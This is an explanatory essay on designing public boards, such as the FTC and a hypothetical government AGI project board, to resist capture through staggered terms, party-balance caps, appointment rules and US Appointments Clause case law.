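# Staggered terms, party balance and divided appointment: designing public boards that resist capture

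## What board composition rules are and what they guard against

Governments give some decisions to a small group that votes instead of to a single official. Any public body that works this way is a board in the broad sense, whatever the law calls it. Central banks, election commissions, constitutional courts and many regulators are examples. Composition rules determine who sits on a board and for how long. They set the number of seats, the length of terms and the appointing authority (the person or institution entitled to fill a given seat), and sometimes limit how many members may come from one party. Separate removal rules determine when someone may fire a member. Lawmakers use both kinds of rules for insulation, meaning any legal arrangement that makes a body harder for the government of the day to direct.

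The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has most of the common rules in one paragraph of statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the president nominates the five commissioners and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three may belong to the same political party, a rule known as a party-balance cap. In practice, presidents have usually given three seats to their own party and left two for cross-party appointees, who do not belong to the appointing president's party. The Senate committee behind the 1914 act that created the FTC wrote that the new body "should not be open to the suspicion of partisan direction", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025).

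Terms last seven years and are staggered so that no two end in the same year. To start the rotation, the first five commissioners took terms of three, four, five, six and seven years. A chart from the FTC (2018) shows that terms ended each September from 1917 to 1921, none ended in 1922 or 1923, and the cycle began again in 1924. On that calendar, a president who serves four years sees two to four seats come open on schedule. The president who took office in January 2025 could expect two, in 2025 and 2026.

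Some of the smaller clauses matter as much as the well-known ones. A person who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, so an early resignation does not disturb the rotation. A commissioner whose term has expired stays on as a holdover until a successor arrives. A vacancy does not reduce the remaining commissioners' powers. The section sets no quorum, the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for a board to act.

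The same paragraph of the Code lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the classic wording of for-cause protection. That limit no longer has legal force, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president must be able to remove commissioners at will, meaning without giving a reason. The composition rules survive. Yet in mid-November 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026), the commission had two members, both Republicans, three empty seats and one pending nominee, also a Republican, without breaking the cap of three members from one party.

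### Capture by a leader and capture by an industry

Composition rules guard against capture, meaning control of a board's decisions by one leader, party or faction, against the purpose lawmakers set it up to serve. American writing on regulation mostly uses the word for a different problem, when companies come to steer the regulator that supervises them. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, cite an early example, Samuel Huntington's 1952 argument that the railroads had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission, the oldest of the modern federal commissions.

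Capture by a regulated industry and takeover by a president call for different rules, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. The way to structure an independent agency depends on what it should be independent from, as Metzger (2011) observes in *Designing Agency Independence*, a review that covers Rachel Barkow's article on interest-group capture, *Insulating Agencies*. Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s it was clear that the independent commissions suffered from capture and poor decisions just as executive agencies did, and that reformers proposed more presidential influence as the remedy. That may work against capture by a railroad, but it doesn't help when the president is the one taking over the board.

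The difficult words in the definition are "against the purpose". The FTC statute lets the president's party hold three of the five seats, so when a new president gains a majority as terms run out, the board is working as designed and has not been captured. Some people would go much further, including the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. He has called presidential removal authority "necessary to ensure democratic accountability", in a statement quoted in Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026), and the majority in *Slaughter* reasoned similarly. On that view, a president who directs the FTC is doing what voters elected him to do. The argument has some force for a board that carries out ordinary policy, but much less for one that exists to check the leader, such as a constitutional court, because leaders would then be choosing the people who scrutinize them.

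Composition rules need to be in place from the start, before an industry or a leader gains control of the board. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a response to Barkow, concedes that Congress could in principle restructure an agency that an interest group already controls, but warns that the wait might be very long. A leader who controls a board has at least as much reason to block reform as an industry does.

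### Five ways to take over a board

Firing members is the quickest way to capture a board. *Dismantling Independence*, Piper's analysis for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, counts 20 members with for-cause protection whom President Trump fired or tried to fire in little more than a year. They sat on 12 of the 17 full-time federal boards whose members have such protection.

Firing a board member only empties a seat. To gain votes, a leader has to fill seats with loyalists, either after firings or as terms run out. Party-balance caps and Senate confirmation make this harder. A drafter can also split the seats among several appointing authorities, or require a supermajority vote, such as three-fifths or two-thirds, to approve an appointment.

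A leader can benefit just as much from leaving seats empty. If the law sets no quorum, the remaining members hold all the power, and a leader who already has their loyalty gains little by nominating anyone else. With a quorum requirement, enough vacancies shut the board down, which suits a leader who wants it to do nothing. After President Trump's firings, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, and the National Labor Relations Board both went several months without a quorum and could not decide cases. The direct remedy for deliberate vacancies is a fallback rule, which sets who fills a seat, or what happens to a decision, when the normal procedure fails.

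Members also leave voluntarily, and a leader can wait for that or encourage it. By custom, an FTC chair leaves the commission after a new president designates someone else as chair, as Lina Khan did in early 2025. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe a wave of resignations among ordinary commissioners at several agencies, and they suspect a link with chairs who have taken control from their colleagues. Financial pressure can also lead members to resign. Alvaro Bedoya, one of two FTC commissioners whom the president had dismissed, was suing to keep his seat when he resigned in June 2025. The dismissal had stopped his pay, and the rules on commissioners limited what other work he could take. Those rules presumably exist to keep commissioners independent of the businesses they regulate, but here they made a member easier to push out.

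A leader with enough support in the legislature can also pack a board, which means changing its size, terms or appointment rules to change who holds the majority. Power can also shift without any change to the seats. Until 1950 the FTC's members chose their own chair. President Truman's reorganization plan of that year gave the choice to the president, and gave the chair control over most staff appointments, the distribution of work and the spending of funds. The plan kept all five seats but made the chair considerably more powerful than the other members. Truman presented it as a way to improve operations, and it need not be read as an attempt to gain control.

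These methods work best in combination. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has nearly the same rules as the FTC, with five members, fixed terms and a limit of three members from one party. In May 2025 the president removed its three Democrats and nominated no replacements. One of the remaining Republicans then resigned, leaving the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, to exercise the whole commission's authority alone. Piper notes that he went on issuing safety standards and settling with companies. In July 2026 the Election Assistance Commission lost all three of its remaining members to dismissal or resignation, as Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

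| Way of taking over | Rule aimed at it | What the FTC statute has |
|---|---|---|
| Fire members | For-cause protection, which is a removal rule; no composition rule prevents a firing | The clause, unenforceable since June 2026 |
| Fill seats with loyalists | Party-balance cap, Senate confirmation, several appointing authorities, supermajority rule for appointments | Cap of three and Senate confirmation, with the president as the only appointing authority |
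| Leave seats empty | Holdover clause, quorum, fallback rule | Holdover clause only |
| Wait for or induce resignations | Staggered terms, with replacements serving only the unexpired term | Both |
| Change the size or the rules | Size, terms and appointment rules in a constitution, or in a law that only a supermajority can amend | Nothing; an ordinary act of Congress can change them |

### Why the other rules now matter more

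Lawyers long treated for-cause removal protection as the most important safeguard. Bednar (2025), in *‘Slaughter’-ing Humphrey’s Executor*, calls removal protections the hallmark of independence for almost 140 years. Datla and Revesz likewise found that writers almost always define an independent agency by this one feature, although their own survey of statutes found no feature that every such agency shares. Other safeguards depend on removal protection, since a seven-year term means little if the president can end it at any time, and a cross-party appointee is a weak check if the president can fire them over a vote. Congress therefore wrote the rules as a set, and *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (2015) traces the template of party balance, fixed terms and "good cause" removal back to the 1880s. The 2026 ruling has probably ended removal protection for most boards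 that wield executive power, with the Federal Reserve as the main exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress can still use, including Senate consent, quorum requirements and supermajority voting on a board's decisions. More now depends on the remaining rules, but some of them are weaker because they relied partly on members whom the president could not fire.

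Price (2026) doubts that the loss is large. In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, he argues that legal and practical independence were only loosely connected to begin with. He cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis, which found little correlation between tenure protections and federal agencies' reputations for independence. He also notes that attorneys general long guarded their own legal judgment, although presidents could always fire them. Even if Price is right, this is limited comfort to a drafter, because a new board starts without a reputation and a statute cannot create one.

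### A board over a government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI project board would have authority over a state-run project to build AGI, or would oversee it. A board with authority makes the decisions itself, while an oversight board inspects and reports, and may be able to veto a few listed steps.

Existing boards already make decisions about AI, and those decisions can closely follow the president's policies. Within days of the 2026 ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, finds that the statement closely tracks the administration's wider AI agenda. In it, the FTC also claims that federal trade law could override certain state AI laws. An AGI project board would have direct control over the AI systems themselves, and three of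 its decisions would be especially valuable to anyone trying to capture it.

One decision is who may use the most capable AI systems, at what scale, and with which safeguards switched off. If the systems match people at most intellectual work, a faction with sole access would have something like a huge extra staff of analysts, lawyers and programmers that its rivals lacked.

The systems also follow instructions that set whose orders take priority, which requests they refuse, and what they report and to whom. An improper order to a ministry passes through many officials, any of whom may object, leak it or resign, whereas a changed instruction could reach every copy of a system at once with few people aware of it. It is uncertain how reliably the systems would obey such instructions, but a leader who wanted control would want to influence how they are worded.

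The board might also decide how the systems may be used. It could decide, for example, whether military commanders may rely on them to choose targets or attack foreign networks. Domestic use may be more tempting to a leader worried about losing office, who could use the same systems to monitor opponents, sift through their communications or help run a police force.

A captured FTC can do serious damage, but courts can review many of its orders and a later majority can reverse its policies. A later majority might not be able to reverse the decisions of an AGI project board in time. A few months of exclusive access might be enough to make the next scheduled vacancy irrelevant, which is a reason to doubt that staggered terms would be sufficient on their own. Deadlock, a vote in which no option reaches the number required, is also more harmful when events move quickly and the board is deciding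 whether to shut down a dangerous system.

The choices in designing such a board come in a rough order because the early ones narrow the later ones. Before drafting begins, there is a political question of why a governing coalition would agree to limit its own power to appoint. The next question is what the law allows. In the United States, anyone who holds a continuing federal post with significant authority is an officer of the United States, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause limits who may appoint officers. This rules out some attractive designs. The drafter can then divide the seats among the permitted appointing authorities, choose the vote needed to appoint and a fallback for when it fails, and decide whether a party-balance cap is worth including if the president can fire members at will. Term lengths, staggering and reappointment follow. Quorum and voting thresholds come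 after those because they depend on how many seats there are and who fills them. Protection against packing comes last because it has to cover all the other rules.

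## Why a governing coalition would limit its own power to appoint

A party that has just won power can usually fill the seats on a public board with people who share its views. Composition rules limit that power, and they normally need the party's own votes to pass. Political scientists give two main reasons why it might support them. The party may fear what its opponents will do with the board after a later election, or the politicians who set up the board may not trust one another to keep to their deal.

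Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that election winners limit their own control over an agency because they fear what their successors would do with it. They can give a new agency any structure they like, but they do not own it, and the next winners have every legal right to undermine it. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, lists the defences he described, such as detailed statutes, professional staff, few political appointees and court-like procedures. Lewis (2004), restating the argument in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, adds fixed terms and party-balance rules. All of these also constrain the winners who adopt them. Moe thought winners would accept structures they would "never favor on technical grounds alone", because a clumsy agency is still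 better for them than one that serves their opponents.

The next winners could repeal the rules, but Moe argued that American laws tend to last because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a bill. He and Michael Caldwell expected much less insulation of this kind in parliamentary systems, where a new majority can undo it in a single vote.

### Distrust inside the coalition

In a 1987 article, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that procedures let a coalition guide an agency without having to watch it. Their 1989 sequel, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, takes into account that coalition members may want different things. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president compromise on how strictly to control air pollution, and the agency then drifts towards what the president originally wanted. Correcting it takes a new law, which the president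 can veto. Even if the agency drifts so far that all three object, they now bargain from a new starting point and will probably not reach the same compromise. The coalition therefore needs to protect the deal before the agency makes its first decision.

They expect the coalition to use this protection to "stack the deck" in favor of its constituents, through rules on who takes part in decisions, what information the agency must use and who bears the burden of proof. In one of their examples, a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, but for chemicals the regulator had to prove the danger. They call the result an "autopilot", because if the favored groups later change their minds, the agency changes with them and Congress need not pass another law.

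A coalition can use composition rules for the same purpose, by reserving seats for the groups it favors or letting a friendly legislative leader fill some of the seats. The winners in Moe's account want a board that nobody can easily control, while a coalition that stacks the deck wants one that keeps favoring its interests. The two statutes might look alike. A drafter who wants to prevent capture should check whether a clause would still appeal to its sponsors if their opponents made the first appointments.

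### When insulation is worth its price

A small example shows when a party should want rules that insulate a board from the governing party's control. Suppose control of the board is worth 1 to a party, control by its rival is worth 0, and an insulated board is worth 0.6 whoever governs. Let *p* be the party's chance of holding power later. Without insulation, the board is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, so the party prefers insulation if *p* is below 0.6.

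With two parties, the rival has a 1 − *p* chance of winning and makes the same calculation. Both want insulation only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the favorite would rather gamble on winning.

A risk-averse party prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average, so it would choose insulation over a wider range of election odds. A common way to model this is to take the square root of each payoff, which leaves 1 and 0 unchanged but raises the insulated board's payoff from 0.6 to about 0.77. A party with a 70 percent chance of winning would now choose insulation, which it would have refused before. McCubbins and colleagues think legislators are often risk-averse, either because voters punish unpredictable policy or because they are almost certain of reelection and have little to gain from a gamble.

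Other assumptions move the threshold too:

| Assumption | The party prefers insulation if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.60 |
| Risk aversion (square root of each payoff) | 0.77 |
| The rules bind at once, and the present term matters as much as the later one | 0.20 |
| A rival who wins repeals the rules half the time | 0.43 |
| The president can fire members, so the board is worth 0.8 to the party in office and 0.2 to the party out of it | 0.50 |

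The third row describes the usual situation of a party that already governs. It gives up 0.4 today for protection it may never need, so it has to be quite pessimistic about its odds before the trade makes sense. The last row roughly describes American boards since *Trump v. Slaughter*. At a threshold of 0.5, the two parties never both strictly prefer the rules, whatever their odds, unless they are risk-averse. If that is roughly right, the ruling has made composition rules harder to pass and weaker once in place.

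### Close elections and weak parties

The example treats the choice as a single bet, but parties compete for power repeatedly. Rui de Figueiredo modeled this repeated competition, first in a working paper, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001). In each period, chance puts one of two groups in power. That group carries out its own program and decides whether to overturn the other's. If only one program stands, its owner gets a payoff of 1 and the other group gets 0. If both stand, each group gets β, a payoff between 0 and 1. Each group leaves the other's program alone until the other overturns one of its own, and from then on retaliates whenever it is in power.

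The stronger group is more tempted to cheat. If it wins with probability γ and values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, cooperation lasts only if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − γ). If δ is 0.9 and each group is equally likely to win, β must be at least 0.55. If the stronger group wins 80 percent of the time, β must be at least 0.82, because that group seldom faces retaliation. Close elections therefore make restraint easier, the opposite of what Moe's argument suggests. This version suits parliamentary systems best, since neither group can protect its decisions from later reversal.

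De Figueiredo then let each group insulate its program only once, the first time it holds power. Insulating makes the program permanent but reduces its value to the group. Both groups insulate if the loss is small, and neither does if it is large. In between, only the weaker group insulates, because it cannot expect to return to power soon. As elections become closer, this middle range shrinks, so the groups are more likely to make the same choice. The published article, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), concludes that only electorally weak groups insulate where many actors can block a law, and that the conditions for insulation are rare.

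His historical cases fit the argument, though he offers them as illustrations, not tests. When Congress set up federal radio regulation in 1927, broadcasters and listeners both wanted it and nobody expected strong opponents later. Congress gave the new commission wide discretion and let individual commissioners decide on licenses by region instead of requiring the full commission to hear appeals. Tariffs, by contrast, were contested, and each party rewrote the other's. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. When the Democrats got another chance in 1934, they tried to make lower tariffs last by moving authority from Congress to the president, which suggests that a weak party seeking durable policy may not choose a board.

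### Constitutional courts as insurance

Tom Ginsburg, a scholar of comparative law, applied similar reasoning to constitutional courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which studies Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. Politicians who write a constitution without knowing who will win the first elections have reason to want a strong court, because it gives the losers somewhere to challenge the winners. Ginsburg compared this to insurance, with the court's limits on them if they win as the premium and its protection if they lose as the payout. A party that is sure of winning expects mostly the limits, so it has less reason to want a strong court.

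Losing can also do far more harm in a new democracy than in a dispute over tariffs, since the winners might prosecute their opponents or change the election rules. If the rival's control is worth −1 instead of 0, the threshold in the basic example rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and even a coalition clearly favored to win might accept limits on its power to appoint. That makes the theory more plausible for courts and election commissions than for an ordinary regulator.

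### What the data on US agencies show

In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), David Lewis tested whether fear of a hostile president leads to agencies that are more insulated from presidential control, using US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He used five measures of insulation, including whether the agency had a multi-member body and whether its heads served fixed terms. His main proxy for political conflict was divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress. Agencies created under divided government tended to be more insulated, but only when the majority opposing the president was large enough to get its way.

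Patrick Corrigan and Richard Revesz disputed this in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies* (2017), arguing that Lewis's own models show less insulation under divided government in almost all plausible scenarios. In their new data on 68 agencies that Congress created by statute between 1887 and 2015, divided government as such was statistically significant in only one of 13 estimations, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The Senate and the president's popularity mattered more. They wrote in *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that Congress was less likely to protect agency heads from removal when the president was popular, and more likely to create independent agencies when a Senate majority opposed to the president was larger. These factors, however, explained little of the variation.

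Lewis replied in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*. He conceded that he should have separated fixed terms from removal protection, and that his book had given no margin of uncertainty for its predictions. With that margin added, divided government still appeared to raise insulation once the House majority reached about 57 to 63 percent. For four of the five measures, however, he could not rule out that it had no effect. His criticism of Corrigan and Revesz's data is also serious. They began with agencies that still existed in 2015 and left out units inside larger departments, so 53 of their 68 agencies had some insulation and there was little variation to explain. They also wrongly date the Department of Labor to 1977.

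The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both datasets suggest that a large opposing majority matters and that a narrow one may not. Lewis notes that in the Corrigan and Revesz estimates, raising an opposing Senate majority from 50 to 60 percent makes an insulating feature 25 to 36 percentage points more likely, against a baseline of about 33 percent. Neither dataset tests Moe's argument very directly, because divided government measures conflict with the current president, not a party's expectation of losing later. Presidential popularity is ambiguous too, because a popular president's party may expect to stay in office, but a popular president can also bargain harder against limits.

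There is better evidence that insulation lasts. Close to 60 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by the time of Lewis's 2004 article, and a change of party in power sharply raised the risk. Agencies with insulating features survived longer. Lewis argues that they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. But survival does not prove that a board stayed independent. The Consumer Product Safety Commission still existed in law when one commissioner held all its power.

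### Sabotage and bad forecasts

Moe gave a strong reason not to treat every insulating rule as self-restraint. Winners usually need some of the losers' votes, and losers who dislike an agency's mission want it to fail. According to Wikisum's notes, he expected these losers to ask for procedures that cause delay, rights to appeal, and appointment rules that let politicians influence the agency. Congress designed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, in this way. Labor unions added rules to force the agency to act, while business obtained a fragmented structure that made action harder.

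A board may have an even number of seats or a high voting threshold to stop one party from taking over, or because someone hoped for deadlock. The legislative record may show who asked for the clause. The drafter can also test it by asking what the board could still do if half its members wanted it to do nothing.

The models also assume that legislators can predict how a structure will work, but often they cannot. McCubbins and colleagues describe how courts read the 1970 clean air law as requiring protection for air that was already clean, which Congress had arguably not anticipated. By then Congress could not restore the original compromise, and in 1977 it rewrote the agency's procedures to guard against further surprises. Fixed terms are a more recent example. Lewis found little evidence that the Congresses that created the independent commissions intended fixed terms to do anything other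 than protect members from removal. After *Slaughter*, fixed terms no longer give that protection on most boards.

### Choosing the moment

A drafter has the best chance of getting limits on appointments adopted before an election that either side could win. Once the result is known, the winner has less reason to agree to them. A defeated party that still holds office for a few weeks badly wants to insulate the board, but its successors will see the rules as an attempt to keep its appointees in place and will try to repeal them.

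Delaying the start of the rules can also make a governing party more willing to accept them. In the example, a governing party that would give up control immediately agrees only if its chance of winning is below 0.2. If the rules begin only after the next election, the threshold returns to 0.6. The first appointments must also wait until then, or the current government can fill every seat before the limits apply.

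In the United States, the data suggest an opening for such limits when a majority of around 60 percent in Congress, also the share of the Senate needed to end debate on most bills, faces a president of the other party. Such periods are uncommon, so it makes sense to have a bill drafted in advance. A scandal can also create an opening, as Watergate did for the Federal Election Commission in 1974. The rules should go into the law that creates the board, because Moe thought the choices made at an agency's founding usually outlast later ones. For an AGI project board, that means setting the rules early in the project, before any party can expect the technology to keep it in power.

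## Who may lawfully fill the seats of a US federal board

On most US federal boards, it would be unconstitutional for each party's leaders in Congress to name some of the members, even if a coalition had agreed to share control of the board. The Appointments Clause does not let Congress or its leaders appoint officers.

The Gray Center's *Appointments and Executive Branch Staffing Session 2* (2026) sets out the four methods of appointment that the Appointments Clause allows. By default, the president nominates an officer and the Senate confirms the nominee. For inferior officers, who work under another official, Congress can pass a law that lets the president alone, a department head or a court make the appointment. Principal officers, who generally report directly to the president, always need Senate confirmation. The available methods depend largely on a seat's powers, so a drafter should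 settle what the board will do before dividing up the seats.

### When a board member is an officer

An officer holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority. Almost every board seat is a continuing post, even when members serve fixed terms, because the duties pass to the next member. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), the exceptions in the case law are people who do an occasional job, such as a surgeon who examined pensioners when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him (1879), or a merchant who valued the goods in one customs dispute (1890).

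Congress also cannot avoid the Clause by letting a long-standing post expire and then renewing it, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) points out. The office advises the executive branch, and courts need not follow its opinions. Even a post in a short-lived body may count as continuing. In March 2026 a federal district court let several states pursue a claim that the head of the Department of Government Efficiency held a continuing post, partly because the post would exist for at least 18 months. Seats on a board that lasted only as long as an AGI project would probably be continuing posts too.

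A president might set up such a board by executive order. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether the Appointments Clause covers people who exercise significant authority but do not hold a post that Congress created. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that the president cannot create offices. Creating the board by statute avoids that dispute.

The leading case on significant authority is the Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which concerned the first Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC had six voting members. As Law & Liberty's *Enforcing the Separation of Powers* describes, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the Speaker of the House each appointed two, on the recommendation of party leaders. The president chose the other two. This seemed a sensible way to stop either party from controlling the body that polices elections.

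The Court allowed congressional appointees to the FEC to collect and publish information and to investigate, since Congress could give the same work to one of its own committees. But only properly appointed officers could make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who could receive public funds or sue violators. The Court gave Congress 30 days to rebuild the commission and treated the commission's past decisions as valid.

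Later cases have clarified who counts as an officer under *Buckley*. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were officers even though the commission could review their decisions. Board members can therefore be officers even if a higher official hears appeals from their decisions. People who only give advice usually are not officers. It is unsettled whether awarding grants or signing contracts makes someone an officer, although the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2007 that the power to sign contracts for the government does. An AGI project board that bought computing power or paid developers should assume that its members are officers.

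Members can also become officers without any change to the law that created their board. The US Preventive Services Task Force only recommended health screenings and other preventive care when Congress established it by statute in 1999. Its members became officers in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required insurers to cover some of what it recommended. A drafter who relies on a board being advisory should say in the statute that its recommendations have no legal effect. A later Congress could still give them legal effect, possibly without noticing the consequences for the members' appointments.

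Limiting congressional appointees to one or two seats on a board, where they would always be outvoted, does not make their appointment lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019) reasons that all voting members share in a board's authority, because otherwise no single member of any board would be an officer.

### How Congress tried to keep a foothold

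After *Buckley*, the president appointed the FEC's voting members, but two officials of Congress stayed on as non-voting members. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) held that their membership was also unconstitutional. Congress could influence the commission through hearings, funding, legislation or direct communication, the court wrote, but could not name its agents to "membership on an entity with executive powers". An observer's seat for a congressional leader on an AGI project board would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason.

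Congress made a more elaborate attempt with Washington's airports. The federal government owned National and Dulles airports and ran them until 1987, when it handed them to a new regional body, the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority, under what Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit describes as a 50-year lease. States, the District of Columbia and the president named the Authority's directors. Congress then placed a Board of Review above the directors, made up of nine members of Congress who were supposed to serve in their "individual capacities". Eight of the nine had to come from particular committees.

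In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a board with federal powers whose members had to be appointed from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The lists did not have to contain more names than there were openings. This, together with Congress's control over committee seats, gave Congress effective control of the appointments.

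Congress tried again, replacing the rule that reviewers had to be members of Congress with qualifications that few people could meet unless they were current or former members of the transportation committees. Congressional leaders still supplied the names. The Authority could ask for more names but was unlikely to, because it could lose some of its powers if filling the seats was delayed. The D.C. Circuit rejected the new version in 1994, and the Board of Review was eventually abolished.

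Both courts considered who actually chose the appointee, not just who formally made the appointment. *Congressional Power Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, similarly argues that the principles that forbid direct appointment by Congress also restrict its indirect means of influence.

### Principal and inferior officers

An officer's rank depends mainly on supervision. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court found that certain military judges were inferior officers, although their work was important. A Senate-confirmed official oversaw their procedures and could take them off judicial duty without giving a reason, and a higher court within the executive branch could review their rulings.

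In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce had too much power for inferior officers, because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions to cancel patents. The Court removed the statutory bar on review so that the director of the patent office could overrule the judges, but it did not require new appointments by the president and Senate. If a bill gives an independent board the wrong appointing authority, a court might similarly leave the members in place and give someone else power over their decisions. The bill could reduce this risk by stating that, if a court rejects an appointment method, the president and Senate will fill the seat and the board will keep its powers.

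In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the members of the Preventive Services Task Force were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could fire them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. Their status did not depend on the Secretary reviewing every recommendation or being able to order the Task Force to make one. The Court did not decide whether the power to fire or the power to block would have been enough alone, so a drafter who wants board members to be inferior officers should provide both.

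*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) used a looser test. It concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor whom a special panel of judges had appointed to investigate one matter. The Court found her an inferior officer partly because her duties, jurisdiction and tenure were limited. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks *Edmond* replaced this approach, while a Heritage Foundation essay maintains that the Court has never overruled it. But the essay accepts that an officer must now have some supervision before Congress can bypass the Senate, so the disagreement matters little to someone writing a new statute.

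These cases make it harder to design a board that can resist a president. If a board makes final decisions and answers only to the president, its members are principal officers, and the president nominates all of them. Congress can let someone else appoint members only if it places the board under an official who can overrule it. The president can dismiss that official too, unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies.

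In *Braidwood*, the superior controlled the Task Force through the power to stop its decisions from taking effect. Comparable control would be a problem for a board whose main power is to refuse permission, because it would probably mean that the superior could override a refusal, such as a veto on the release of a dangerous AI system.

### Choosing who appoints an inferior officer

Letting the president appoint alone is quick, but it removes the Senate's check, so it makes capture by a president easier.

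A department head can be a cabinet secretary or the whole membership of a free-standing commission, such as the SEC, so one board can appoint another beneath it. Department heads may let their staff search for candidates, but must make or approve the final choice themselves.

Congress can also let courts appoint inferior officers, and these include the ordinary federal courts and some specialist tribunals, such as the Tax Court. In *Morrison*, judges chose a prosecutor, and judges know prosecutors' work well. The Court added that a judicial appointment would be improper if it were incongruous with the courts' normal functions. Choosing the supervisors of an AI laboratory might fail that test, and no case is similar enough to settle the question.

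A board's statute should name the appointing authority and use the word "appoint". In *Braidwood*, the statute only required a lower-ranking official to "convene" the Task Force. The Court had to combine it with a 1966 reorganization plan, which Congress ratified in 1984, to find that the secretary had the power to appoint its members. The government won, but clearer wording might have prevented the long lawsuit.

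A board's statute should also say whether anyone can serve on the board temporarily. In March 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the president has inherent authority to designate acting officials when his duties require it, "at least where no statute precludes it". The opinion concerned acting members of the boards of two foreign-aid foundations. Some courts have rejected the claim, and litigation continues. If the claim is right, the president can fill vacant seats without the Senate unless Congress has forbidden it, so an explicit ban on acting members is worth including.

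The president may be able to dismiss even members appointed by a court or department head. The Congressional Research Service considers that question open since *Slaughter*.

### Nominee lists

People who cannot lawfully appoint board members can still recommend candidates. The best precedent is the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use in sentencing. At least three members had to be federal judges, whom the president selected after considering a list of six names from the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, including the service of judges alongside non-judges. The Court thought it reasonable for judges to have a significant voice because sentencing is part of the courts' business. It also suggested that the list might discourage the president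 from using the appointments for political purposes.

The president had to consider the Conference's list, which had twice as many names as the minimum number of judges' seats. The airport lists could contain exactly one name per opening. There is little law on lists that fall between these two cases. The executive branch objects to binding lists when the people who write them are outside the appointing authority's control. In 2017 the Justice Department opposed a bill that would have made the president choose the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, from names supplied by a seven-member panel, arguing that this would violate the Appointments Clause.

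The safest form is a list from congressional leaders or professional bodies that the president must consider but may reject. The statute could also require the president to explain publicly why he or she chose someone else, though the D.C. Circuit warned in the *NRA* case that even a burden on the president's choice may raise constitutional questions. Much of the list's practical effect depends on the Senate, where a majority can refuse to confirm anyone who is not on it, and no court would order senators to vote otherwise. When the president's party controls the Senate, however, the list may have little effect.

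### Qualification rules

Congress may set "reasonable and relevant" qualifications for an office (*Myers v. United States*, 1926). For example, it could probably require two members to have experience in computer security. The second airport board illustrates the limit, since its qualifications were so narrow that they nearly identified the people Congress wanted.

Presidents have often objected to the qualifications Congress sets for appointees, especially those concerning party membership. In 1989 the Office of Legal Counsel called it impermissible for Congress to require that a fixed number of a commission's members come from a particular party. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a bill that set party requirements for the trustees of a scholarship foundation, but said he would treat them as "precatory", or advisory.

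Courts have said little about whether statutory qualifications bind the president. The challengers in the *NRA* case also attacked the rule that no more than three FEC commissioners may come from one party. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the question because it could not tell whether the rule had limited the president's choices. A drafter therefore cannot be sure that a court would enforce a qualification against an unwilling president. The Senate can still reject an unqualified nominee, and the requirement gives senators a public reason to do so.

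### Boards that only investigate and advise

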